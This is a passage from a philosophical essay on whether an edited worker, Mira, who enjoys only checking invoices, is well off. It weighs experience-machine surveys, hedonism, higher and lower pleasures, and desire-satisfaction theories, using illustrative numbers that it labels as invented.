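Most people say they would refuse to plug into Nozick's experience machine. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports surveys of four first-year classes, two in marketing and two in philosophy. Of the 79 students who read Nozick's own story, 66, or 84%, chose reality. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 34% of those who refused ignored something the story stipulates, for instance by worrying that the machine might break down.

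Felipe De Brigard had already reversed the story in 2010. In his version, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man comes to your door, says that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you want to be unplugged. De Brigard put this to groups of 24 students and varied what he told them about their real lives. When he told them nothing, 54% chose reality. When the real life was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50% did, and when it was in a maximum-security prison, only 13% did (3 of 24 students). De Brigard attributes these results to status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025), he still holds that this bias, along with aversion to risk, may account for people's reluctance to plug in.

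The Internet Encyclopedia's article gives only the prison figure, which makes the reversal look more dramatic than it was. A dislike of prison could explain that result without any bias. The other two groups are more telling, because about half of them chose reality, compared with 84% of Weijers's students. But with 24 people in a group, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way, and the two sets of students differed. Rowland (2017) also points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that the reversed story has the opposite bias, because the machine is now the familiar place.

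Weijers tried to remove the bias by making neither life more familiar than the other. In his story, a stranger called Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and nearly all his happiest experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one for good. The students had to say what was best for Boris himself, ignoring his family and friends. By Weijers's count, about 55% of the 77 who read this version said he should choose the machine. In slides for a 2018 workshop, *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018), he put the gap between the results for Nozick's story and this one at 40 points. He attributed 12 of them to neutralising the status quo, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 16 to removing other distractions. If that is right, familiarity explains less than a third of the change.

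Some of the remaining reluctance to enter the machine may be about other people. Weijers asked 140 Americans, recruited online, whether they should accept a place in a machine themselves, and 42% said yes. He then told another 101 that all their family and friends had already taken places in separate machines and would be out of reach either way, and 68% said yes. This suggests that many people refuse the machine more to keep their friends than to stay in touch with reality. Mira's edit left her in touch with reality but ended her friendships, so she may have lost what many of these people were unwilling to give up.

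Rowland objected that Weijers's story offers Boris much more pleasure in the machine than in reality, so someone could think that contact with reality is good for him and still send him to the machine. Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and gave it to 81 people recruited online. Seventy-three chose reality. Judging by their explanations, seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or thought that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

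This result isn't decisive. If the two lives are equally pleasant, choosing the real one means giving up no pleasure, so anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism should choose it just in case. Buscicchi, who wrote the Internet Encyclopedia's article, calls this the freebie problem. He also criticises Rowland for leaving out the answer "they are equally good". Rowland replies that only one of the 73 said it made no difference, and that most explained their choice by saying reality matters in itself. That is fair evidence of what people believe, but not of how much pleasure they would give up for reality.

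Together, the surveys fit a view Rowland describes, in which pleasure is the weightiest good but not the only one. On that view, Mira could be well off even though hedonism is false. With the invented numbers, the edit raised her pleasure by 22 points a day, so it left her worse off only if what she lost was worth more than 22 points a day, not counting the pleasure she had got from it.

None of these stories is quite like Mira's. The closest is in *Nozick's experience machine* (Hindriks and Douven, 2018), which compares the machine with a pill. According to Buscicchi, the pill changes how people feel but not how they perceive the world, and 53% chose pleasure when offered the pill, compared with 29% for the machine. Buscicchi thinks the pill raises a different question, whether feelings should suit the circumstances, which is close to the question about Mira. But someone could take the pill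 and still be interested in her friends, so the 53% is weak evidence of how people would judge a life with nothing in it but invoices.

### Is it our reaction or her life?

A hedonist can accept all these results and still say that people are judging by their own tastes, the mistake Bostrom warned against when thinking about emulated workers. The surveys partly support this. If Boris's life in the machine looks better to people when he is a stranger, their own attachments probably do distort what they say about themselves.

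*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) offers a way to check for one such distortion. Its main example is a safe way of raising human intelligence. Someone who opposes both an increase and a decrease must think that the present level is the best one, or close to it, and owes a reason for thinking so. In a passage quoted in LessWrong's *Reversal test*, Bostrom and Ord allow that people can often give such a reason, so the test doesn't show that it is always wrong to prefer things as they are.

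The firm's edit made Mira enjoy checking invoices more and care about everything else less, and the reversal test gives a different result for each change. Anyone who objects to the added enjoyment should say whether she would be better off hating invoices more. Hardly anybody thinks so, and this objection does look like attachment to the familiar. But a critic who thinks it bad for Mira to care less about other things can agree that it would be good for her to care more, for example by taking up a second choir or a fourth language. That critic isn't defending the status quo, so the test doesn't count against the objection. A critic who thinks Mira had about the right number of interests can give an ordinary reason, which is that someone with too many has too little time for each. The reversal test therefore supports an edit that only adds enjoyment of invoices much better than it supports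 the edit the firm made.

Bostrom's warning should stop us from inferring that Mira is secretly miserable, but a critic of hedonism already agrees that she is happy and thinks she is missing something anyway. Telling him that she doesn't feel the lack only repeats what he has granted, unless there is an independent reason to think that what she doesn't feel can't matter to her welfare.

Crisp's draft gives one such reason. He argues that friendship, achievement and understanding nearly always bring enjoyment, so people who want to be happy do best to pursue them for their own sake, and we learn to value them without counting the pleasure. A hedonist can treat this habit as a good rule of thumb that fails in unusual cases. Mira's case is very unusual, because the edit cut the normal connection between having friends and being happy. Even if hedonism were true, this habit would explain why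 people feel sorry for her. But a critic who believes friendship is good in itself would also expect people to feel sorry for her, so the explanation makes hedonism easier to defend but no more likely to be true.

Crisp also imagines a woman, R, who writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries and has every virtue, but takes no pleasure in any of it. He doubts that her life is of any value to her. Many people who reject hedonism would share this doubt, which is a good reason to think that no life goes well without enjoyment. But Mira has plenty of enjoyment, and R's case is no evidence that enjoyment is enough for a good life.

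## Does it matter that the pleasure is taken in monotonous work?

The calculation that put edited Mira 22 points a day ahead of her old self counted a point of pleasure in an invoice as equal to a point of pleasure in a song. Many philosophers who give pleasure a large place in welfare wouldn't accept that, because they think the value of an enjoyment depends partly on what the person enjoys. Since Mira now enjoys only invoices, counting that pleasure for less would lower the value of every good hour of her day.

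Suppose a point of pleasure from invoices counts for only a fraction of an ordinary point. Edited Mira's sixteen hours came to +32 and her old day to +10, so the two days are equal when the fraction is 10/32, about 0.31. If the fraction is lower, the edit made her worse off. The last column of the table shows the day the engineers could have given her, with ten hours of enjoyable invoices and her evenings left alone.

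| Weight of invoice pleasure | Old day | Edited day | Invoices and evenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 32 | 38 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 16 | 28 |
| 0.31 | 10 | 9.9 | 24.2 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 18 |

Discounting the pleasure Mira takes in the invoices can make the edit a loss for her without making her life a bad one. At a weight of 0.2 she has 6.4 points a day, which is less than before but still good on balance, and only a weight of zero changes that. Someone could also leave the invoices at full weight and count the choir, the friends and the Portuguese for more, but they would need a weight above 2.2 for the old day to come out better. Whether the edit was a loss therefore depends on what could show that the right weight for the invoices is 0.9 or 0.1.

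### Asking someone who has tried both

John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, in reply to critics who had said that a philosophy built on pleasure was fit only for pigs. Gibbs (1986), in *Higher and Lower Pleasures*, explains that Mill's test of quality was the preference of people "competently acquainted" with the two pleasures being compared. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, that one is more valuable. Crisp's reader who would not give up *Pride and Prejudice* for any amount of lemonade is a judge of this kind.

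Such a judge could even say how many hours of invoices would make up for an hour of choir. An hour of choir was worth +3 to Mira and an hour of invoices +2, so if only the amount of pleasure mattered, an hour and a half of invoices would be enough. A judge who required 4.8 hours would be giving invoice pleasure a weight of about 0.31 relative to choir pleasure. If no number of hours would be enough, which Mill thought possible with some pairs of pleasures, then adding up hours is the wrong way to compare them.

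It is hard to find a judge between the two lives. Edited Mira has known both and prefers invoices without hesitation, but the firm edited that preference, so her answer is mostly evidence that the edit worked. Before the edit, Mira would have chosen choir, but she had never felt what edited Mira feels when the totals agree. The engineers could try restoring her old wants and leaving her memories of the invoice years. Having known both lives, she would presumably go back to the choir and regard the invoices as a sort of fever. But that answer would come from her restored wants, just as edited Mira's comes from the new ones.

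When experienced judges disagree, Mill goes by the majority. Copying ruins that rule, because the firm could run ten thousand copies of the edited Mira and secure a large majority.

Mill could exclude edited Mira as a judge. He thought nobody who remained equally susceptible to both kinds of pleasure had ever calmly preferred the lower kind. People who seem to prefer it, he thought, have usually lost the capacity for the higher kind because their work and company gave them no time or opportunity to use it. This describes edited Mira rather well, except that the firm removed her capacity overnight, while Mill expected drudgery to do so over years. But requiring equal susceptibility also excludes unedited Mira, who could get no pleasure from invoices. The only qualified judge is the Mira in the table's last column, who likes both. Her answer would be evidence, although the engineers would have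 influenced it by deciding how much she likes invoices.

Mill contrasted bodily pleasures with those of the intellect, the feelings, the imagination and the moral sentiments, so his distinction might not count against pleasure in checking invoices. Spotting that a supplier has billed twice for one pump exercises the intellect, and Mill gives little reason to rank the pleasure of doing so far below that of singing.

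Susan Wolf (2007), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, raises a deeper difficulty about judges of this sort. If a judge's approval makes an activity valuable, it is hard to see why an imaginary judge's approval should count when actual people's approval doesn't. If the judge only detects value that is already there, we still need to know what that value is.

### Rating the thing enjoyed

Feldman treats pleasure as an attitude toward an object, so some of the hedonisms he constructs adjust a pleasure's value for its object as well as its strength. One adjustment is for truth. A man who is delighted that his wife loves him benefits less if she doesn't. Mira loses nothing by this adjustment, because when she is pleased that an invoice matches its delivery note, it does match. Another adjustment is for what Feldman calls altitude, the idea that some objects of pleasure rank higher than others,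 however strongly people enjoy them. The last is for how far the object deserves to be enjoyed, which deals with pleasure in other people's pain. Enjoying a correct invoice isn't shameful, but it isn't obvious that the invoice deserves sixteen hours of delight a day.

Feldman's adjustments allow for a number like 0.31 but don't determine its value. We would need a view about which things are worth enjoying to set that number.

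Some philosophers build such a view into welfare itself. On the account in Kagan's *Well-being as enjoying the good* (2009), welfare consists in enjoying good things, and how much of it a person gets depends on how much pleasure she feels, how valuable the good is, and how fully she possesses it. If these three factors are multiplied, and checking invoices has a value of 0.4, Mira gets 0.8 an hour, or 12.8 a day, which is still more than on her old day. If she also never learns whether her queries were right, so that she only half possesses the achievement, she gets 6.4 a day, which is less than on her old day.

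Kagan also requires a genuine connection between the pleasure and the good, including a belief that the thing is good. The description of Mira doesn't specify what the edit made her love. She may be pleased that suppliers get what they are owed and that nobody cheats them. Or she may just love seeing two numbers agree, and would be as happy with a stack of dummy documents. Her pleasure per hour and the mistakes she catches could be the same either way, but she enjoys the good that her work does only in the first case.

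Parfit ends his appendix, *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, with a harsher version of the idea. Hedonists, he says, argue that because knowledge or love would not be good for someone who took no pleasure in it, only the pleasure matters. He thinks this is a bad inference, because a whole can be worth more than its parts are worth separately. Perhaps, he suggests, what is good for us is to have knowledge, rational activity, mutual love and an awareness of beauty while strongly wanting them, and either half alone has little or no value. "Pleasure with many other kinds of object has no value", he writes, and for those objects the weight would be zero.

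Parfit suggests only that this theory might combine what is most plausible in the others, and he doesn't choose between them. Even if the theory is right, it isn't clear that Mira has no well-being. She has lost love and music, but checking invoices is a rational activity, if a humble one.

Valuing Mira's pleasure at zero also seems too low, even if checking invoices is worthless. If her pleasure were worth nothing to her, the firm could remove it and leave her checking invoices with indifference, and she would be no worse off. I doubt that many people who pity Mira would accept that. Thomas Hurka (2019) makes the related objection that intense enough pleasure might make up for missing goods such as knowledge. Rachels (1998) goes further in *Hedonic Value*, rejecting the division into higher and lower pleasures and arguing that pleasure has value even when its object is bad. Hurka suggests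 that a theory with several separate goods may do better if it makes each good worth more to a person who has little of it. On that theory, Mira's pleasure would still count, but a small friendship would benefit her more than a better mood.

### Sisyphus and the man who counts grass

In the Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to roll a stone up a hill forever, and each time it rolls back down. In *The Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1967) imagines that the gods take pity on him and put a substance in his veins that makes him want to roll stones. The gods will now let him satisfy his only desire forever.

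Taylor first says that making Sisyphus want to roll stones adds no meaning to his life, since the stone still rolls back. To find what would add meaning, he imagines that Sisyphus wants to build a beautiful temple and that the stones stay at the top until he has finished it. Sisyphus would then have nothing to do but look at the temple for ever, which Taylor thinks would be infinitely boring. Taylor concludes that the doing was what mattered all along, as it does for birds that cross the globe each year and would gain nothing from a comfortable cage. "The meaning of life is from within us", he writes. If so, Mira's life has about as much meaning as anyone's. But in a later magazine article, *The Meaning of Life (III)*, Taylor held that lives are meaningful only if they are creative, and a checker who passes or queries documents all day would probably fail that test.

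Taylor's Sisyphus has a compulsion to roll stones. Once he gets one to the top, he is restless for another, but Taylor doesn't say that he enjoys it. Wolf's happier "Sisyphus Fulfilled" loves rolling stones more than anything else, which makes him more like Mira. Wolf still thinks something is missing, because nothing comes of his efforts. In her view, people's lives have meaning when they love things that are worthy of love and engage with them actively, and fulfilment from an unsuitable object is less desirable than fulfilment from a suitable one. She considers meaning distinct from happiness, but part of a fully successful life.

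Wolf can think of only two ways someone might find stone-rolling fulfilling. Either the drug has deluded him, so that he sees something in the stones that isn't there, or it has dulled his mind, so that he no longer notices how futile the work is. Both leave him worse off in at least one respect. Mira fits neither description, since the firm planted no false beliefs and left her intelligence alone. Wolf could reply that Mira is merely pleased. Wolf thinks that finding an activity fulfilling includes seeing it as good independently of one's own liking for it, and she wouldn't call even the deep pleasure of eating a perfect peach fulfilling. But Mira can see that her work is independently good, because it stops firms paying bills they don't owe. She would be deluded only if she thought it was good enough to deserve her whole life.

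It may matter that the gods drugged Sisyphus and the firm edited Mira, as a later section discusses, but John Rawls describes a case in which nobody has been tampered with. As Parfit retells it, a man wants to spend his life counting the blades of grass in different lawns, though he knows that he could make great progress in some useful part of applied mathematics instead. Parfit thinks that we may be unable to accept that counting grass is best for him, but Rawls was prepared to accept this in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Many people feel much the same about the grass counter as they do about Sisyphus, which suggests that they are reacting at least partly to the activity and not only to the drug.

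### Monotonous, trivial and useless

Sisyphus and the grass counter do work that is monotonous, trivial and useless. Mira shares only part of their situation, so a verdict on them may not apply to her. Work is monotonous if one hour of it is much like the next, trivial if little depends on it, and useless if nobody gets anything from it. A nurse who reads the same monitors all night has a monotonous job that is neither trivial nor useless. An argument about football is usually trivial without being monotonous. Few mathematicians would call a great theorem trivial, even if it is never of use to anyone.

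Mira's work is monotonous but useful. If she checks 300 invoices a day, and one in a hundred is wrong by an average of 200, she catches errors worth 600 a day. A single invoice matters little, but the errors she catches add up over a year. So the best reason for giving her pleasure in the work a weight near zero, that nothing comes of the work, doesn't apply to her.

Wolf argues that usefulness makes a life more meaningful only if it connects with what the person cares about. If Sisyphus's stones happened to keep vultures from attacking a nearby town, and he neither knew nor cared, his life would be no more meaningful. She also mentions assembly-line workers who know that their work has value but take no pride in it, and who reasonably feel that their lives lack something. The Mira who likes only matching numbers is somewhat like this Sisyphus. The Mira who cares about the suppliers has the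 pride that the assembly-line workers lack. A firm that wanted its workers to be well off would therefore have a reason to make them love what the work achieves, even if workers who loved matching numbers checked just as many invoices.

Mira's work is monotonous but doesn't bore her, so the usual complaint about monotonous work doesn't apply. Wolf tentatively suggests that an activity is a better source of meaning the more it challenges someone or develops her abilities, and Mira's work uses only a small part of hers. Wolf also imagines a man who copies out *War and Peace* by hand and a woman whose life revolves around a goldfish. Another copy of the novel and the comfort of a fish may each be worth something, but neither seems worth so much of a life when there is so much else to do. The most serious complaint about Mira's work seems to me to be that her invoices take up too much of her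 life in the same way.

Wolf's worry may not be enough to reverse the verdict, though. It concerns how much of Mira's day goes to invoices, and nobody thinks an accountant wastes her life by enjoying a normal working day. If eight hours of invoice pleasure count in full and the other eight count for nothing, edited Mira still scores +16 against her old +10. She scores lower than before only if fewer than five hours a day count. But she scores far below the life with invoices and evenings, which would total 34, with eight hours of work counted in full, two counted for nothing, and six hours of friends and music. Wolf's worry therefore suggests that the firm took too much of Mira's life for invoices, though she may still have gained from the exchange.

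Wolf admits that she has no satisfactory account of what makes some things worth loving, and calls this an unsolved problem in philosophy. She is inclined to be generous about what counts. Anyone as unsure as she is should be wary of giving honest, useful work a low weight, and especially wary of giving it an exact weight.

### Is this still hedonism?

Ranking pleasures by their objects may mean giving up hedonism. Bramble's *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (2016) defines hedonism strictly, so that any two beings who felt the same pleasures and pains in their lives must have been equally well off. Suppose the firm feeds one Mira real invoices and another Mira convincing fakes, and both feel exactly the same. On Bramble's definition, no hedonist can say that the first Mira is better off, but Feldman's adjustment for truth implies that she is. A reviewer of *Pleasure and the Good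 Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews complained that the adjusted theories rely on standards that have nothing to do with pleasure, and that Feldman seems to remove the problem by definition.

Feldman replies that several supposed rivals of hedonism are equivalent to forms of it. If pleasure is always pleasure in something, the object is part of the pleasure, so being pleased by a real match and being pleased by a false one are different pleasures. On every version he defends, a life without pleasure contains nothing good. He and Bentham agree on this, and it excludes the joyless novelist R from the good life. But the weights given to different pleasures still come from something other than pleasure, so adopting an adjusted hedonism doesn't avoid the claim that things can be bad for Mira even though she doesn't mind them.

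Mill's test has a similar problem. If the judges prefer the choir because it is more pleasant, they have only measured the amount of pleasure more carefully, and Bentham could agree with them. If they prefer it for any other reason, something besides pleasure is affecting their ranking. A hedonist may rank enjoyments by how much people enjoy them, but she can't claim that the ranking shows anything more than quantity.

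A strict hedonist can still object to monotony, because repetition is a fact about the pleasures themselves. Bramble argues that a pleasure that feels no different from earlier ones adds nothing to the welfare of a life as a whole. A milder version would be that each of Mira's days adds 1% less than the day before. Her first day adds 32, the next 31.68, and the total can never exceed 32/0.01, or 3,200. That is less than the 3,650 from one year of her old life, assuming that her old days, with new songs to learn and a language half finished, did not also add less over time.

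This is the only discount here that a hedonist can apply without ranking invoices below anything else. It is still odd, since Mira enjoys her work as much on her thousandth day as on her first, and nothing she feels suggests that her enjoyment has become worth less. A firm could also avoid the discount easily by giving her more varied invoices.

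## Is the worker well off if she has what she wants?

A desire theorist, unlike someone who discounts Mira's pleasure in invoices, needs no standard of what is worth enjoying. On his view, the choir was good for Mira because she wanted to sing, and checking invoices is good for her now because she wants to check them. Edited Mira gets what she wants all day, so she seems clearly well off. But whether the edit made her better off depends on how the theorist adds up wants and how he treats the wants the firm overwrote.

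### Which wants count

On the usual version of the theory, a desire is satisfied when what the person wants happens, whether or not she feels satisfied. If Mira wants suppliers to get what they are owed, and the firm secretly discards her queries, she is as pleased as ever but doesn't have what she wants.

Most desire theorists count only what a person wants for its own sake. Before the edit, Mira might have wanted to finish the books by five only to get to choir. If the choir had cancelled practice, finishing by five would have done her no good.

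In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2019), the philosopher Chris Heathwood argues for a further restriction, because people use "want" in two senses. He borrows an example from Justin Gosling, who imagines longing for a walk in the country but going, with a sinking heart, to comfort a depressed acquaintance. In one sense Gosling most wanted to make the visit, since he freely chose it. In another sense he didn't want to make it at all, because nothing about it appealed to him. Heathwood thinks that only wants of the second kind, where something genuinely attracts a person, bear on her welfare. Warren Quinn gives an extreme case of wanting without attraction, a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees, for no reason. It is hard to believe that turning on each radio makes his life go better.

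The firm could have made a Mira who reached for the next invoice without being drawn to it. A theorist who counts any disposition to act as a desire would call her well off, but Heathwood would not. The actual Mira enjoys her work and doesn't merely crave it, so she meets his condition.

### Adding them up

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Mira's wants before the edit have a total strength of 50. She wants to sing (12), see her two friends (10) and keep learning Portuguese (8), and she does all three. She also wants more interesting work (12) and free afternoons (8), but gets neither. Edited Mira wants only to check invoices (20), and she does. The table compares equal periods of the two lives.

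| Rule | Old life | Edited life |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction alone | 30 | 20 |
| Satisfaction minus frustration | 10 | 20 |
| Share of desire satisfied | 60% | 100% |

Counting satisfied desires alone can't be right, because frustrated desires would then not lower her score. The old Mira would score 30 even if she also had a thousand points of unmet desire. Counting the share of desire that is satisfied has a different fault. If the edit had left her with only a desire of strength 1 to see the next invoice, she would still score 100%.

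Subtracting frustration from satisfaction avoids both faults. *The Problem of Defective Desires* (Heathwood 2005) defends a simple theory that uses this rule. A person's welfare is the total strength of her satisfied desires minus the total strength of her frustrated ones. On this rule the edit raised Mira's welfare from 10 to 20, because it removed 30 points of satisfaction and 20 points of frustration and added 20 points of new satisfaction.

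This result depends heavily on the strength assigned to Mira's new want for invoices. If it were 9, the edit would have been a loss. Her choices don't show whether the right figure is 9 or 20, because they rank her wants without measuring their strength. She would turn down a holiday for another invoice, but she wants almost nothing else, so even a mild liking would rank first. We might measure a want by how strongly its object attracts someone, but we would then have to compare the pull of a song on one mind with the pull of an invoice on an altered one.

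Even with the favourable figure, a desire theorist has the same complaint against the firm as a hedonist does. The engineers could have removed only Mira's frustrated wants, which would have left her with a balance of 30. If they had also given her the love of invoices, and she had time for everything, her balance could have been 50.

### A lifetime's supply of a drug

Parfit thought that adding up satisfied desires led to an absurd result. He imagines injecting you with an addictive drug, so that you wake every morning for the rest of your life with an extremely strong desire for another dose, which he always supplies. Neither the desire nor the drug is pleasant or painful, although the desire would become very painful if you had to wait more than an hour. The rest of your day is unchanged. If the morning desire has a strength of 5, adding up satisfied desires gives you 5 more points each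 day, but Parfit didn't think that he would have benefited you.

He suggested counting only a person's preferences about her life as a whole, or about large parts of it. Most people would prefer a life without the injections, so on this theory the drug does them no good. In Mira's case, the theory has the same problem as Mill's appeal to experienced judges, since the edit changed her preference overnight. Edited Mira may also have no preference of this kind until someone asks, because she wants the next invoice and seldom thinks years ahead. Heathwood, in his survey *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, objects that some people, and presumably all animals, have no desires about their lives as a whole, yet their lives can still go well or badly.

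Heathwood answers Parfit differently. If the addict finds himself taking the drug without enthusiasm, he resembles Quinn's man with the radios and gains nothing. If the drug really appeals to him every morning and has no side effects, he does gain, and "addiction" is the wrong word for his condition, because doctors and psychologists normally use it for a habit that interferes with someone's work, relationships or health. Parfit's injection would then be more like introducing a friend to a dish or hobby that she comes to love, which most people would call doing her a favour.

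This seems a good answer to Parfit, but it helps Mira less. Parfit's addict keeps everything else he had, whereas Mira's new hobby replaced her friends and her music. Her love of invoices looks like an addiction to work by the definition Heathwood uses against Parfit, because it interferes with her relationships. On Heathwood's theory, this damage counts as a loss of 30 points of satisfaction, but the frustration the edit removed and the new want it satisfied outweigh that loss.

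### Satisfying wants and making them

The political theorist Brian Barry proposed in 1989 that desire theorists could favour making desires satisfied and be neutral about making satisfied desires. He modelled this on a slogan from population ethics that favours making people happy and is neutral about making happy people. Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, calls the view that new satisfied desires benefit a person "proactive", and the view that only satisfying her existing desires can do so "reactive".

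The distinction reverses the verdict on the edit. Without the 20 points for the want that the firm created, edited Mira scores 0, down from 10 before the edit. She is then worse off, because the edit removed more satisfaction than frustration.

Christoph Fehige's example of Kate supports the reactive view. Someone paints the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red, then gives Kate a pill that makes her wish the tree were red. This hardly seems to do her a favour. Desires are also supposed to be satisfied by changing the world, and changing the desire instead seems like cheating. The firm had a pile of invoices to process and made a woman who wanted to process them, which looks a lot like giving Kate the pill.

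But the reactive view has trouble with ordinary cases. People do benefit their friends by getting them interested in things. Dietz also points out that a carefree teenager may have no strong desires about her life at fifty, but dying at sixteen would still be a great loss to her. Most of what she would miss is the satisfaction of desires she doesn't have yet.

Dietz's other difficulty arises once the new desire exists. Suppose that someone hypnotises a woman into wanting a copy of *The Song of Roland*. The hypnosis may have done her no good, but now that she wants the book, it seems clear she would benefit from getting it. Similarly, even if the firm harmed Mira by editing her, taking away her invoices now would harm her again. But if the invoices benefit her now, the 20 points seem to belong in the sum after all, which would make the edit a gain.

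Dietz considers several solutions and thinks that each has serious problems. On one of them, a desire doesn't count from the point of view of someone deciding whether to create it, but it counts for everybody else. The firm then couldn't cite Mira's love of invoices as a reason for the edit, but a bystander could truthfully call the edit good for her, so how well off she was would depend on who was asking. The proposal also fits Mira's case poorly, because the firm was deciding whether she would keep her old wants as well as whether she would gain a new one. Taken literally, it would mean that the firm couldn't count the choir either.

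Fehige's solution is to count only frustrated desires. Satisfying a desire is then like repaying a debt, which leaves a person no richer than if she had never borrowed. This explains why Kate gains nothing from the pill and the addict nothing from the drug, and why satisfying a desire helps someone who already has it. But on Fehige's view the old Mira scores −20 and the edited Mira scores 0, so the edit is a gain of 20, twice the gain on the simple theory. Although the view was designed to give no credit for creating satisfied desires, it supports Mira's edit more strongly because it gives full credit for removing frustrated ones.

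Zero is also the best score anyone can have on this view, so edited Mira's life is as good as a life can be, but no better than never having been born. Fehige accepts such conclusions, but few others would. Her score would be the same if the firm removed all her desires instead of giving her a love of invoices.

Another of Dietz's cases, which Dale Dorsey takes from Richard Arneson, is closer to Mira's. An athlete can pursue his Olympic ambitions, with mixed success, or take a pill that makes him want only to be competent at shuffleboard, which he will easily achieve. Dorsey accepts that the pill would raise the athlete's welfare, but thinks he has no reason of self-interest to take it. Dietz finds this position unstable, because people who think the pill would be a tragedy for the athlete presumably think it would make him worse off. That seems right. A desire theorist who agrees that the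 pill would make the athlete worse off needs a different theory from the simple one, which doesn't imply this. One who disagrees should accept that the edit benefited Mira too.

### The wants that the firm overwrote

So far, Mira's old wants have stopped counting once the firm removed them. Someone could argue that they still count, so that every evening without choir frustrates a desire she used to have. Richard Brandt came to think that desire theories could not deal well with such changes. Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, illustrates Brandt's problem with a man who has wanted rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party all his life. A week before the party his tastes change, and from then on he wants easy listening. He wanted rock and roll for far longer, but it would be absurd to think that playing it would be better for him.

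Heathwood's solution is to count a desire as satisfied only if the person wants the thing and gets it at the same time. On this view, the man at the party benefits from easy listening. Mira's wish to sing stops counting on the night of the edit, so the empty evenings that follow do not make her worse off.

The edit was much less like a change of taste in music than this treatment suggests. Some wants seem to be conditional on their own continuation. Mira presumably wanted to learn Portuguese only as long as it interested her. But people don't usually want to stand by old friends only as long as they feel like it, and most of them would be horrified to learn that they would stop caring. Heathwood discusses a theory on which past desires lapse only if they were conditional in this way. The wishes of the dead about their own remains would then still count, since nobody wants a burial only while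 she is alive to want it.

If Mira's wish to keep seeing her friends was unconditional, it is still frustrated after the edit, and its 10 points count against her. Edited Mira's balance then falls from 20 to 10, the same as before the edit. If her wish to sing was also unconditional, her balance is −2. So a desire theorist who counts even a few past desires could think that the edit made her worse off. But he would also have to think that a man who once swore to be a priest, and has since happily lost his faith, is worse off every day for not being ordained. In started Mira's case, no running emulation had the old wants, so they count against her only if the dead accountant's wants count as hers.

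In that paper, Heathwood prefers a version of the theory on which someone benefits when she believes that she is getting what she wants, and suffers when she believes that she isn't. On the last evening before the edit, Mira still expected years of singing, and that expectation was good for her while it lasted. If the firm had warned her, she would have spent the evening in dread. On this theory, the secrecy was better for her welfare, even if it violated her rights.

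### What would she want if she knew more?

Many desire theorists count what a person would want if she knew all the relevant facts and vividly appreciated them. The usual reason is that people can want things that are bad for them, such as a slice of pie containing something they don't know they are allergic to. This version might seem to offer a way to set aside edited Mira's preference.

Edited Mira isn't ignorant of anything that matters. More information about singing wouldn't make her want to sing, just as more information about stamps wouldn't make most people want to collect them. Heathwood points out that full information need not end a strange desire.

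The theorist could instead idealise the mind Mira had before the edit. A fully informed version of her would know exactly how much edited Mira enjoys a matching delivery note. She might be tempted, but she would probably still choose her friends. Dietz makes a similar point in general terms: an idealised version of someone's present self has no particular reason to endorse desires she has yet to acquire, while an idealised version of her future self will already have them. The answer depends on which mind the theorist starts from, and hardly at all on the added information.

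There is a case for judging by the desires of the unedited mind. If the firm may appeal to desires it has created, the victim of any sufficiently thorough edit will approve of the edit. But edited Mira has to live the life, and the main attraction of a desire theory was that it wouldn't impose goods on people who don't care for them. James Griffin raised this difficulty with the example of caviar. He might come to love it with enough training, but giving it to him now, untrained, would not benefit him, and choir practice would not benefit edited Mira for the same reason.

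One reply is to ask what a fully informed adviser would want for the person as she actually is. Suppose the adviser is the unedited Mira. If the edit is permanent, she would probably want edited Mira to have plenty of invoices, since nothing else would please her. If the engineers can undo it, she would want them to. She might also be so disgusted by what she had become that she would want the firm to switch edited Mira off. Heathwood notes that an adviser can feel contempt for her ignorant self, and that requiring the adviser to want what is good for the person makes the theory circular.

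### Heathwood's defence, tried on Mira

Heathwood thinks none of these repairs is needed. In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, he goes through the kinds of desire that people think it bad to satisfy and argues that the simple theory can deal with all of them. Someone who drinks from a polluted river satisfies his thirst, which is good for him in itself, but the illness frustrates so many of his other desires that he is worse off overall. So a defender of the simple theory can still criticise a desire for the effects of satisfying it.

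He treats artificially aroused desires in the same way, taking the example of a man who stays up late watching infomercials and ends up longing for a vacuum cleaner that cuts hair. If he no longer wants the thing when it arrives, getting it does him no good. If he can't afford it, the purchase frustrates other desires. But if he is delighted with it and can pay, Heathwood thinks that he is better off, and that an objectionable process behind a desire doesn't by itself make the desire defective. (Whether such a desire is less the man's own is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

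Mira's desire passes all these tests. She still wants the invoices when they arrive, they do her no harm, and getting them frustrates none of her other desires. Heathwood also considers the complaint that an implanted desire conflicts with someone's "true self". He can make sense of this only as a conflict with many of the person's other desires. If the engineers had left Mira with some longing for the choir, her love of invoices would conflict with it, and Heathwood could criticise the edit. Because they removed that longing, her love of invoices has nothing to conflict with. Awkwardly, the more of someone's mind an engineer overwrites, the fewer grounds this defence gives for objecting to the result.

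Heathwood thinks people pity her anyway because they mistake a life that lacks things like excellence, dignity or achievement for one that is low in welfare. On his view, these are separate ways for a life to rank high or low, and we want them as well as welfare for ourselves and for those we love. He thinks that Rawls's grass counter has a life that lacks excellence, but that stopping him from counting would harm him. The accountant's sister could then mourn what had become of Mira and still admit that she was well off.

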